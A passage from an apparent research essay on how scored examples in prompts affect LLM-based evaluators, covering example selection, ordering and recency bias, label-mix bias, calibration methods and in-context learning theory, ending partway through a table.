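Random selection can miss rare scores. If a tenth of the pool has low scores, four random examples will include none of them about 66% of the time, and twelve will include none about 28% of the time. Stratified selection avoids this but makes rare scores look common, which is probably why it hurt ICE on consistency.

Cluster-based selection sorts the pool into groups of similar texts, ignoring their scores, and picks examples that represent the groups. The prompt then covers different kinds of answers, but the mix of scores is left to chance. Weak answers that resemble each other form a group and are represented in the prompt, but if each is weak in a different way, they may all be missing. In *SteLLA*, clustering consistently improved agreement with human grades. When the prompt contained a single example, clustering raised Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement corrected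 for chance) by about 0.2, presumably because a typical answer is a safer choice than a random one.

Similarity-based selection chooses examples separately for each text to be scored. A small model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program retrieves the human-scored examples from the pool whose embeddings are closest to the new text's. The mix of scores therefore varies between texts, and if the closest examples all have a score of 4, the evaluator gets no examples of any other score.

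Mishra and colleagues compared retrieving the closest texts overall with retrieving the closest texts within each category, which guarantees that every category appears. On the manifestos, Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.551 with the eight closest texts overall and 0.513 with 98 examples spread over all 49 categories. Random examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons. So for this task, relevant examples mattered more than covering every category.

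They also tested a simple program that used no language model and chose the most common label among the same retrieved texts. For Mistral-7B, this vote achieved between 74% and 93% of the improvement that the examples brought on the manifestos and the reports of violence. The language model improved on the vote when the leading labels had about equal support, but the vote was as good or better when all the retrieved texts had the same label. Anyone who retrieves similar examples should run this vote as a comparison, because a good result may have little to do with the evaluator's judgment.

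The benefit probably does not carry over to grading. Texts in the same political category usually share a subject, which embeddings are good at detecting, but texts of the same quality may have nothing else in common. The two summaries of the Queen's Guard story would probably have very similar embeddings, but the experts gave one 2.0 for consistency and the other 5.0.

The Austrian exams provide a small test. Kubesch and colleagues compared three ways of choosing reference texts, all with the rubric in the prompt:

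| Reference texts | Kappa for the final grade | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 20.8% |
| The best, an average and the worst exam, the same for every text | 0.46 | 28.0% |
| The single most similar exam | 0.48 | 30.8% |
| The four most similar exams | 0.47 | 27.9% |
| The most similar exam for each of the five grades | 0.46 | 28.9% |

Every method beat the prompt without examples, but the methods performed about equally well. With one grader, 101 exams and mostly one run per method, the experiment could not have detected a small difference. Still, there is no evidence that looking up similar essays is worth the extra work compared with using three fixed ones.

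The evidence is more favorable in search, where the evaluator judges whether a document is relevant to a query. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites McKechnie and colleagues, who compared seven ways to select examples and recommended showing many from the same query as the document. They tested only one small Llama model, and the method requires human judgments for every query.

### Examples from corrections

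LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes a feature of the company's testing platform that collects scored examples while people use the evaluator. A reviewer who disagrees with a score corrects it and can add an explanation. The platform stores the text, corrected score and explanation, and inserts them into later prompts. By default it uses five examples, and it picks them at random if more are stored.

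Corrections are convenient to use as examples because people already make them in their normal work. But a pool of corrections contains only the evaluator's past errors, and only those that somebody noticed. Suppose an evaluator passes or fails 100 answers and makes 10 errors, 8 of them on answers it should have failed. If reviewers correct all 10, the pool contains 8 fails and 2 passes, even if people would pass most of the 100 answers. A prompt with five examples drawn at random from this pool will contain four fails on average.

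The examples would also be unusual, since they would show bad answers that the model had scored highly and no ordinary bad answers. That may be what the evaluator needs, because it already handles the ordinary ones. But it could start to fail answers that it used to pass correctly, since no example in the pool shows that those scores were right. A simple safeguard is to add some randomly chosen texts whose scores the reviewers checked and left unchanged.

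The pool also becomes outdated. Once the first corrections are in the prompt, the evaluator makes different errors, but the old corrections stay in the pool and can take some of the five places from newer ones. And since reviewers are encouraged to explain their corrections, they gradually add written criteria to the prompt. If the prompt works well, the explanations may be the reason.

### Order

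Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that reordering the examples in a prompt could greatly change a model's accuracy. They had a small version of GPT-3 label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using labeled examples but no instructions. Across every order of the same four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, which is close to guessing, to 93.4%.

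The main cause was recency bias, a tendency to repeat the answers near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples came first and a negative one came last, the model labeled nearly 90% of the sentences negative. The model also favored later answers when it had to complete facts. It gave the answers of the first two examples about 8 percentage points more often than they were correct, that of the third 14 points more often and that of the fourth 16. Even with 16 examples, accuracy still varied widely between prompts, and the largest GPT-3 had the same problem.

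Those models are obsolete, but order still mattered for Llama 3.3 70B on the Austrian exams. Kubesch and colleagues presented the examples as a conversation in which the model guessed each exam's grade and then received the correct one. The model graded too harshly when the examples went from best to worst, and too generously when they went from worst to best. Two mixed orders did worse on very good and very bad exams. Both ended with an exam graded 3, the middle of the scale, so they fit the same pattern of grades shifting toward the last example, although Kubesch and colleagues don't make this connection. They chose the best-to-worst order, which had been the most stable in trial runs.

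If the last example always shifts the scores toward its own, no single order is neutral. Scores can be averaged over several orders, but each order requires another call to the model, and four examples have 24 possible orders. It takes fewer calls to check whether order matters by grading a few dozen texts twice, with the examples reversed the second time. If the average score barely changes, order is probably not a serious problem for that prompt.

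### The mix of scores

The evaluator can also favor whichever score appears most often in the prompt's examples, which Zhao and colleagues call majority label bias. In their experiments, the model overused whichever label, positive or negative, most of the examples had.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the same happens when a model accepts or rejects answers. One model answered questions about videos, and a second model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. The evaluator's prompt described what counts as a match and contained four examples with Yes or No verdicts. The main comparison used 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and changed only the examples. Two people also judged every answer. They disagreed on about one in seven, and another language model settled those cases.

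| Dataset | Yes : No in the examples | Accepted by the evaluator | Accepted by the human consensus | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 : 2 | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 : 2 | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 : 3 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 : 2 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
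| MSVD-QA | 2 : 2 | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 : 1 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

The evaluator accepted far too many answers when three of its four examples were Yes. On NExT-QA, it accepted 66 of the 87 answers that the human consensus rejected, compared with 33 when three of the four examples were No. With mostly No examples, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate, so they did not make it too strict.

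The total number of errors hardly shows the problem. On NExT-QA, the evaluator with mostly positive examples got 73 of 200 answers wrong. The evaluator with one of the balanced sets got 82 wrong, but its errors were split about evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so they mostly cancelled out in the acceptance rate. A developer who uses that rate to report how good a system is would get a figure 30 points too high from the first evaluator and a roughly correct one from the second. Neither would be much use for judging individual answers.

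Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a general leniency in language models, which positive examples add to and negative examples must first cancel. They did not record the probabilities that would confirm this, and their table fits the explanation poorly. A lenient evaluator should accept too much when given balanced examples, but in three of the four balanced cases the evaluator accepted slightly less than people did.

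The claim that the bias goes only one way needs testing with more sets of examples, and more extreme ones. Only one set leaned toward Yes, and it was used for both datasets. Its effect was clearly large, but it also contained a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues point to prompts with a single example, where Yes examples led to acceptance rates 5 and 7 points higher than No examples. On NExT-QA, however, one of the two Yes examples gave a slightly lower rate than one of the No examples, which weakens this support. The examples in these runs could also influence the model that answered the questions.

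The same experiment shows that a single draw of examples can mislead. With one example in the prompt, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws. On the first draw, adding an example raised the rate by 16 points, but the average increase over all five was 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Examples on a longer scale

On a scale with many values, a model may copy a particular number from an example. In *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), language models scored translations. Without examples, the model never gave a 79, but when it was given one example with a score of 79, that became its most common score in the test set. The model had apparently learned which number to write but little about translation quality.

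Newer models do not always follow the examples so closely. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score clock drawings, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The prompt contained a rubric for all six scores. Without examples, GPT-5 avoided 0s and 5s and gave many 1s and 4s instead. The researchers then added 30 human-scored drawings, five for each score.

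| | Rubric only | Rubric and 30 scored drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Drawings worth 0 that received a 0 | 35% | 41% |
| Drawings worth 5 that received a 5 | 22% | 52% |

This is a good result for 30 examples. The best image model Zhang and colleagues trained for the task had an error of 0.52, with a development set of roughly 50,000 scored drawings. But the improvement was mostly at the top of the scale. GPT-5 still scored more than half of the worst drawings too high, even though its examples included five drawings scored 0. The worst drawings matter most for detecting impairment.

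*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) describes a similar failure. The models never gave an article the lowest grade, one star. Every set of examples included a one-star article, but the average scores did not generally fall. The examples tended to make a model's scores for the same article vary more between runs. The paper suggests that if the examples help at all, it may be by adding useful noise before the runs are averaged.

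Examples from only one end of the scale still work badly. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, the model scored too high without examples. High-scoring examples reinforced this tendency, and low-scoring ones did not help either, because they did not show what a very good response looks like. One low, one medium and one high example worked best. On the Austrian exams, Llama 3.3 never gave the top grade until it went through graded exams one by one, including the best and the worst.

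These findings suggest different choices of examples for anyone who wants the evaluator's scores to follow the human score distribution. For a yes-or-no decision, a balanced mix of yes and no examples seems the safest starting point. For a longer scale, I would include examples from both ends, then check on held-out items whether the evaluator uses each score about as often as people do.

### Reference scores and earlier scores

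Two recent experiments included scores in the prompt that contain no information about people's standards. They help separate the effect of seeing any score from the effect of seeing a human one.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave the evaluator one reference answer to a question other than the one being judged, with a score the same model had assigned beforehand. The prompt also listed general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The evaluator scored four answers to each question and succeeded if it scored the best one highest. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of the questions without the reference, 72.4% with a good reference answer and 73.8% with a bad one. A reference from an unrelated category of questions worked as well as a good one from the same category.

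Since no human score was involved, this small gain must come from having a fixed point on the scale. It disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per answer, which gave 81.5% without a reference and 81.7% with a bad one. Their measure depends only on the order of the four answers, so it can't show whether the reference raised or lowered the scores overall. A study of human-scored examples could include a similar control that replaces the human scores with the model's own. If the examples with human scores still did better, the difference would come from those scores.

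Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied scores attached to the text being graded, which can occur when a system revises a text and resubmits it with its previous score. They had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5 with a rubric. In one condition, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a random prior score below 4, the pass mark.

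Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while results for two of the Llama models barely changed. The size of the prior score sometimes made little difference. On one story, GPT-4.1 put 93% of its probability on a 5 without a prior score, but almost all of it on a 4 when given a prior score of either 1.0 or 3.9. The experiment did not test the prior score separately from the attempt number and the mention of a revision, so these may also have contributed.

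A scored example differs from such an anchor because its score belongs to another text and carries information about how people grade. The anchor is a score for the text being graded and, in this experiment, carried no information. The result is still a reason to be careful about what else goes into the prompt. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score did not reduce the effect on the one text where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it. The same instruction did work in a different task, where GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three classes and the prompt contained a wrong earlier label. Removing old scores of the same text is simpler and more reliable.

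### Contextual calibration

If the examples push an evaluator toward one label, one can try to measure this bias and remove it. Zhao and colleagues proposed a method called contextual calibration, which needs no further human labels. They keep the prompt the same but replace the new text with a placeholder that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference for a label must then come from the prompt or the model itself. Dividing each label's probability for the real text by its probability for the placeholder removes this preference.

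In their example, the prompt contains one negative and one positive film review. The model should have no opinion about "N/A", but it gives "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Suppose it then gives a real review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative":

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Second row divided by the first | 0.94 | 1.10 |
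| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The label changes from positive to negative. The review was labeled positive only because the prompt makes every input look somewhat positive, and its probability of "Positive" was lower than that of "N/A". With two labels, the method is equivalent to moving the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. For another prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the best threshold was 68%, at which the model labeled 94% of the reviews correctly. So the model could distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but its probabilities of "Positive" were too high. Across their tasks, contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made the choice of examples matter less. To calibrate the model, they averaged its probabilities for three empty inputs.

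The method assumes that every label is equally appropriate for an empty input. That is reasonable for film reviews but not for grading, where a blank answer should fail. If an evaluator correctly gives a blank answer only a 10% chance of passing, the correction lowers the threshold for a pass to 10%, and the evaluator will pass almost anything.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) identifies another problem, which affects tasks that compare two texts. In one such task, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned toward yes, apparently because the two texts were identical. An evaluator of consistency would probably lean the same way, since a summary that reads "N/A" agrees perfectly with an article that reads "N/A".

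Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the bias from real texts. They average each label's probability over a batch of unlabeled items and divide by that average. On 13 classification tasks with one example in the prompt, this gave better average results with Google's PaLM 2 models than the earlier methods. In grading, though, the batch average mixes the evaluator's bias with the actual quality of the texts. If the average probability of a pass is 80%, the evaluator may be too lenient, or most of the texts may be good. In either case, the method raises the threshold for a pass to 80%. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version with one adjustable parameter fitted to labeled data, which can help distinguish the two cases.

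Both methods need the model's label probabilities, so they don't work with a service that returns only text. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for their overly generous evaluator but did not test it. Balancing the examples is easier, and correcting the scores against a set of human scores avoids guessing how an unbiased evaluator would score "N/A".

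## What the model learns about quality when no criterion is stated

Four scored summaries can bring an evaluator's scores closer to people's even if they show it only which scale to use and nothing about how those people judge. To find out what a model learns from its examples, researchers change one property of the examples at a time and see how the model's answers change. They have mostly done this with simple labeling tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, so the results may not fully apply to grading.

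### Four things that examples can teach

Suppose a prompt contains the manhole summary with its consistency score of 2 and three other scored summaries. From these, a model can learn the output format (a single number from 1 to 5) and the score distribution (for instance, that most summaries get a 5). It may also work out which familiar aspect the scores measure. That aspect probably isn't fluency, since the manhole summary is grammatical but got a 2. Finally, the model may learn a new link between a text's features and its score, such as these annotators' habit of deducting three points for any false statement, however absurd.

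For each of these there is a control, which is either a changed prompt or a simple competitor.

| What the examples may teach | Control | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | Scored examples from another task, on the same scale | Any benefit that remains does not depend on seeing summaries |
| Score distribution | A baseline that knows only how often each score occurs | An evaluator that does no better may have learned only the frequencies |
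| Which known aspect to grade | The same texts and scores, with the scores shuffled among the texts | Any benefit that remains comes from recognizing the task, since the pairs are now meaningless |
| A new link between features and scores | Reversed scores, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2 | An evaluator that follows the examples should reverse its own scores too |

These controls depend on which scores the examples have. Shuffling changes nothing if all the examples have the same score, which can easily happen with SummEval's consistency scores. The evaluator will then do equally well with "shuffled" scores, whatever it has learned. Even with four different scores, a random shuffle leaves one of them on its original text on average, so it is better to average results over several shuffles. Reversal turns a prompt full of 5s into a prompt full of 1s, which changes the score distribution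 as well as the link between texts and scores. Examples scored 5, 4, 2 and 1 avoid this problem because reversing them gives the same four numbers.

Shuffling is also harder to interpret in grading than in labeling. A list of film reviews marked "positive" and "negative" reveals the task even if the labels are random. But summaries scored from 1 to 5 could be graded for fluency or consistency, and unless the prompt names the aspect, only the pairing of texts and scores can reveal which. If shuffling the scores makes the model's grading worse, the model may be missing information about which aspect to grade or about how these particular annotators score. Repeating the test with the aspect named in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

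### Inferring a hidden criterion

One influential theory treats in-context learning as inference about something that the prompt leaves unstated. In grading, this is the annotators' criterion, c. Let D be the scored examples, x the new text and s its score. Then

p(s | x, D) = Σ_c p(s | x, c) · p(c | D)

p(c | D) ∝ p(c) · Π_i p(sᵢ | xᵢ, c)

The top line is a weighted average. Each criterion the model has learned implies certain scores for the new text, and the more plausible the criterion, the more its scores count. The bottom line gives the weights. A criterion's weight is its prior, p(c), multiplied by its likelihood. The prior is how plausible the criterion was before the examples, and the likelihood is how well it predicts the scores in the examples. The sign ∝ means that the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

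Suppose four summaries have scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the summaries with higher scores have fewer errors but are also longer. "Fewer errors is better" and "longer is better" fit these examples equally well, so the weights the model gives the two rules stay at their priors, say 0.7 for errors and 0.3 for length. A new summary that is long and full of errors would score 1 under the error rule and 5 under the length rule, so its expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2.

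A fifth example, such as a short summary without errors, can distinguish the rules. Suppose the observed score has a probability of 0.8 under the annotator's rule and 0.05 under the other. If the annotator counts errors, the weight of that rule becomes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the weight of the other becomes 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 97% and 3% after rescaling.

| Examples in the prompt | Weight of "fewer errors" | Weight of "longer is better" | Expected score |
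|---|---|---|---|
| Four that fit both rules | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| One more, from an annotator who counts errors | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| One more, from an annotator who rewards length | 0.13 | 0.87 | 4.5 |

A single informative example changes the expected score a lot, while a hundred more summaries that fit both rules would not change it. Neither rule would give the expected score of 2.2. ICE returns only the most probable score, so it would give a 1.

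The prior matters just as much. If the model starts out 99% sure of the error rule, one separating example from an annotator who rewards length raises the expected score only to 1.6, a second raises it to 3.9, and a third to 4.9. Each example multiplies the odds in favor of length by 16 (0.8 divided by 0.05), but the score rises little until the odds are close to even, then rises quickly.

The formula goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Xie and colleagues start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that predicts the next word well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it can likewise infer the pattern and continue with "Polish".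 They proved that, with enough examples, the most probable answer becomes the right one, provided that the hidden patterns differ enough from each other. The proof applies to a simplified setting where each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and produces a word at each step.

The proof assumes that the pattern behind the prompt is one of the patterns behind the training documents. For an evaluator, this would mean that the annotators' criterion is among those the model learned in training. If it isn't, the formula gives the most weight to whichever learned criterion comes closest, and more examples only increase that weight.

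### When two rules fit the same examples

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT-3 models labeled examples that fit more than one criterion. One prompt contained 16 examples and no instructions. Every text labeled 1 was a positive film review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could have marked either sentiment or subject. The models were then tested on texts in which the two features conflicted, such as positive restaurant reviews.

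Both models sorted reviews by sentiment far more often than by length, punctuation or topic. For comments labeled toxic or harmless, neither model showed a clear bias toward one feature. Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward the less obvious feature. The table shows how often text-davinci-002, the immediate predecessor of ICE's model, followed that feature on average.

| Change to the prompt | Test texts labeled by the less obvious feature |
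|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Eight of the 16 examples separate the two features | 51.6% |
| An instruction that names the feature | 54.7% |
| Labels that name it, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| A stock explanation after each example | 64.3% |

In the worked example, eight separating examples would multiply the odds by about 4 billion. Here they only brought the model to chance, and one sentence of instruction did slightly better. So the model either learned far less from each example than an ideal learner would, or had trouble applying the less obvious rule at all. Results from a task with pairs of sentences give some support to the second explanation. Separating examples raised the use of genre (government documents or fiction) from 28.7% to 66.0%, but the use of sentence length only from 27.3% to 40.1%.

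This is a problem for anyone trying to reproduce an annotator's unstated standard. A standard close to a common notion of quality needs few examples, but a model might not learn an unusual one, such as a preference for long answers, even from examples that show it clearly. However, the two models date from 2020 and 2022, and they chose between two labels instead of giving grades.

### Random and reversed labels

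Early experiments suggested that the labels in the examples had little effect on models' performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 examples from each of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and replaced every label in the examples with a random one. Performance dropped by at most 5 points, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In most cases, the models still performed much better with randomly labelled examples than with no examples.

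The small loss from random labels shrank further when Min and colleagues drew the labels in their true proportions, so some of it had apparently come from a distorted label distribution. Other changes did more damage. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. The researchers concluded that examples mainly convey the possible answers, the kind of text and the layout. If the same held for grading, an example with an invented score would be almost as useful as one with a human score.

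Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated Min and colleagues' experiment with other models and reached a different conclusion. They measured the probability of the correct label instead of only checking which label was most probable, and they varied the number of examples from zero to the most that would fit. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered the probability of the correct label. The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. They point out that Min and colleagues used 16 examples and mostly smaller models, and that random labels do more harm as the number of examples and the size of the model increase. Random labels would affect an evaluator that averages over its possible scores even when its most probable score stays the same.

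They also gave the models private messages between two of the researchers and had them identify who wrote each one, a link that no model could have known beforehand. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and they improved with more examples. This is the best evidence here that examples can teach a model something new. A person's writing style is like an annotator's private standard in that one can recognize it without being able to describe it. But the models had only two possible answers and saw many short messages, whereas an evaluator may see four long articles.

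With reversed labels, the models learned to call positive reviews negative more often than not, but they remained less certain than with normal labels, and further examples stopped helping. Telling them about the reversal helped only at first. With the neutral labels A and B, they learned faster than with reversed labels, and equally fast whichever letter meant positive, so the obstacle was the meaning of the words "positive" and "negative". Scores also carry meaning, since a model will by default treat a 5 as better than a 1.

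In another test, Kossen and colleagues switched the labels from normal to reversed, or from reversed to normal, halfway through the examples. The models leaned toward whichever labeling rule came last. If an annotator becomes stricter while grading, an evaluator given the examples in the order they were graded would probably lean toward the stricter standard.

Whether a model follows the example labels when they contradict what it already learned depends heavily on its size. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this with prompts containing 16 examples of each class. When all the example labels were reversed, text-davinci-002's accuracy, measured against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model mostly followed the examples. Small models' accuracy barely changed. The original GPT-3 models fell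 to about chance but not below it, so the reversed examples disrupted their answers without teaching them the new rule.

That study also compared PaLM, a Google model, with a version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. With reversed labels, the plain model's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained one never fell clearly below chance. Most evaluators today have had such training, but it does not always prevent a model from adopting unusual standards. The model text-davinci-002 had it too, and reversed its answers more fully than any PaLM model. Si and colleagues struggled to get the same model to use a feature other than sentiment. Reversing a familiar quality may be easier for a model than replacing it with another feature, although the reversed prompts also contained more contrary examples.

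Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition, where the model identifies a task it already knows and does it in the usual way, from task learning, where it picks up a new mapping from the examples. They isolated recognition by using random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols that had no fixed meaning and removing all hints about the task.

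Across 16 datasets, even the smallest models showed recognition, and neither larger models nor more examples improved it much. Learning was weak in small models but improved strongly with model size and the number of examples. With 32 examples, the largest models did clearly better with meaningless labels than with random ones. Two of them needed only 16 examples with meaningless labels to match their results with the normal labels. Learning improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

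By this measure, ICE's four examples should support recognition far more than learning, which fits its near-baseline result with a single example. Pan and colleagues caution that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may instead be matching the examples to a concept it already has. Learning would then be an advanced form of recognition, and in the formula both would be a choice among known criteria.

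### Newer tests of the same conflict

Recent experiments on small models mostly show that familiar meanings are hard to override. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples and an instruction that named the task and its labels.

| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
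| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

(All figures are accuracy against the true labels.)

On film reviews, examples with reversed labels reduced the model to guessing but did not make it reverse its answers. On question pairs, however, eight wrongly labeled examples raised accuracy by 31 points. That gain cannot have come from the model adopting the wrong labels. The examples may have corrected a bias toward one answer or shown the model what kind of comparison to make. Without this control, researchers would have attributed all of the improvement from correctly labeled examples to their labels.

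Krishna Kumar concludes that examples refine what a model already does but cannot redefine its labels. The accuracies give some support to this for eight examples and models of up to 12 billion parameters. The paper's main measure gives no support because it is zero by definition: it counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which no answer can do.

Small models can learn reversed answers under other conditions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) consistently replaced the right answer with a particular wrong one. All the models learned the new rule on tasks that required understanding a passage in the prompt, including two models with only about 1.3 billion parameters. The number of examples also matters. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to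 the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. With fewer than ten examples, models given the examples in the prompt kept solving the original puzzle, so they did worse than a fine-tuned model that was close to guessing.

This is consistent with the slow start that the formula predicts when a rule has a low prior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted a version of the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The examples paired questions with the answers of someone with an unusual outlook, such as a narcissist or a person who believes that life has no meaning. As the number of examples grew, the model's probability of answering in character barely changed at first, then rose steeply and leveled off.

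Bigelow and colleagues could fit this curve only by letting the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, so the hundredth example counts for less than the tenth. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities in new conditions, which differed in how strongly the researchers had altered the model's internal activations. The formula represents these alterations as changes in the prior. The fit is impressive, but it involves only two hypotheses, in character or not, and up to 128 examples. A standard for grading essays could involve dozens of hypotheses, and few people put more than a handful of essays in a prompt.

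*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) argues that the inference view is wrong for at least some prompts. Six base models, not trained to follow instructions, read eight short descriptions of animals, each labeled "cat", and then a description of a dog. They chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when half the examples were labeled "cat" and half "dog". Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but 0% when all eight were.

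When the labels were five different nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four of the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that an ideal learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense, so it should fall back on the sensible answer. But the learner could instead infer the rule "answer with one of these odd words", which fits the examples far better than ordinary animal names do. The formula can therefore explain the result if its hidden rules include rules about which words to use. Still, the inference view is hard to refute if it can always add another rule, and this is a real weakness.

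Whichever explanation is right, the result suggests that prompts in which all the scores are the same are risky. Four summaries with a consistency score of 1.0 fit the rule "always answer 1.0". In one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the correct animal from the middle layers nearly every time, before later layers replaced it with the repeated label. An evaluator might likewise detect a false statement and still give the repeated score. Chat models seem less vulnerable when they receive the examples in their normal chat format. With identical labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 18 points in that format, whereas instruction-trained models lost between 52 and 87 points when the prompt was plain text. Including at least one example with a different score is an easy precaution.

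Recognition and learning may take place in different parts of the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to separate sets of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The researchers conjecture that disabling the learning heads would raise accuracy when the examples have reversed labels, since the model could no longer follow those labels. If grading relies on similar heads, disabling them could show how much of an evaluator's agreement with people depends on them.

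### What graded examples add to a rubric

Nobody seems to have run all four controls on an evaluator whose prompt contains only scored examples. Studies that remove either the examples or the criteria provide indirect evidence. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* also tested Llama 4 on a second set of student essays. One prompt had a detailed rubric and no examples, while another had three graded essays but only a generic rubric. The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

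| Prompt | Ideas | Organization | Style | Conventions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric, no examples | 0.601 | 0.498 | 0.445 | 0.488 | 0.508 |
| Generic rubric, three examples | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.490 | 0.639 | 0.561 |

The examples helped most with conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation). Llama 4 could surely recognize spelling mistakes already, so the three essays probably showed it how many mistakes a student could make before losing points, rather than teaching it a new quality. If so, it learned how strictly to score, and shuffling the three scores would have been a simple way to check this. For ideas, where a grader has to know what the assignment asked for, the detailed rubric did slightly better than the examples.

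In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025), GPT-4o-mini graded students' short answers using either up to five examples for each grade or a rubric written for the question. On two datasets, rubrics that listed the concepts a correct answer needs helped more than any number of examples. On a third, where the rubrics were more general, the rubric did no better than the least helpful number of examples. The advantage of listing concepts makes sense if a correct answer requires, for example, three separate points. A partly correct example shows that something is missing, but the model has to infer which omission lost the student marks.

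### Text the model finds likely

With so few examples, the model's scores depend heavily on the notion of quality it starts with. For essays, that notion is mediocre, at least in base models. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) reports that when 25 base models scored 75 essays without examples, their median correlation with the human scores was 0.41, and no model reached 0.8.

Part of the model's notion of quality may be a preference for text to which it assigns high probability. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ). It is 1 if every token had probability 1, and 20 if the tokens were on average as unexpected as a pick from 20 equally likely ones.

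Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, used perplexity as a quality score, with less surprising texts counting as better. They compared it with three prompts that asked for a score from 1 to 5. One asked about quality in general, another named the aspect, and the longest included a full rubric. None contained scored examples. These are average Pearson correlations with human scores on five of their eight datasets:

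| Texts | Perplexity | General prompt | Aspect named | Full rubric |
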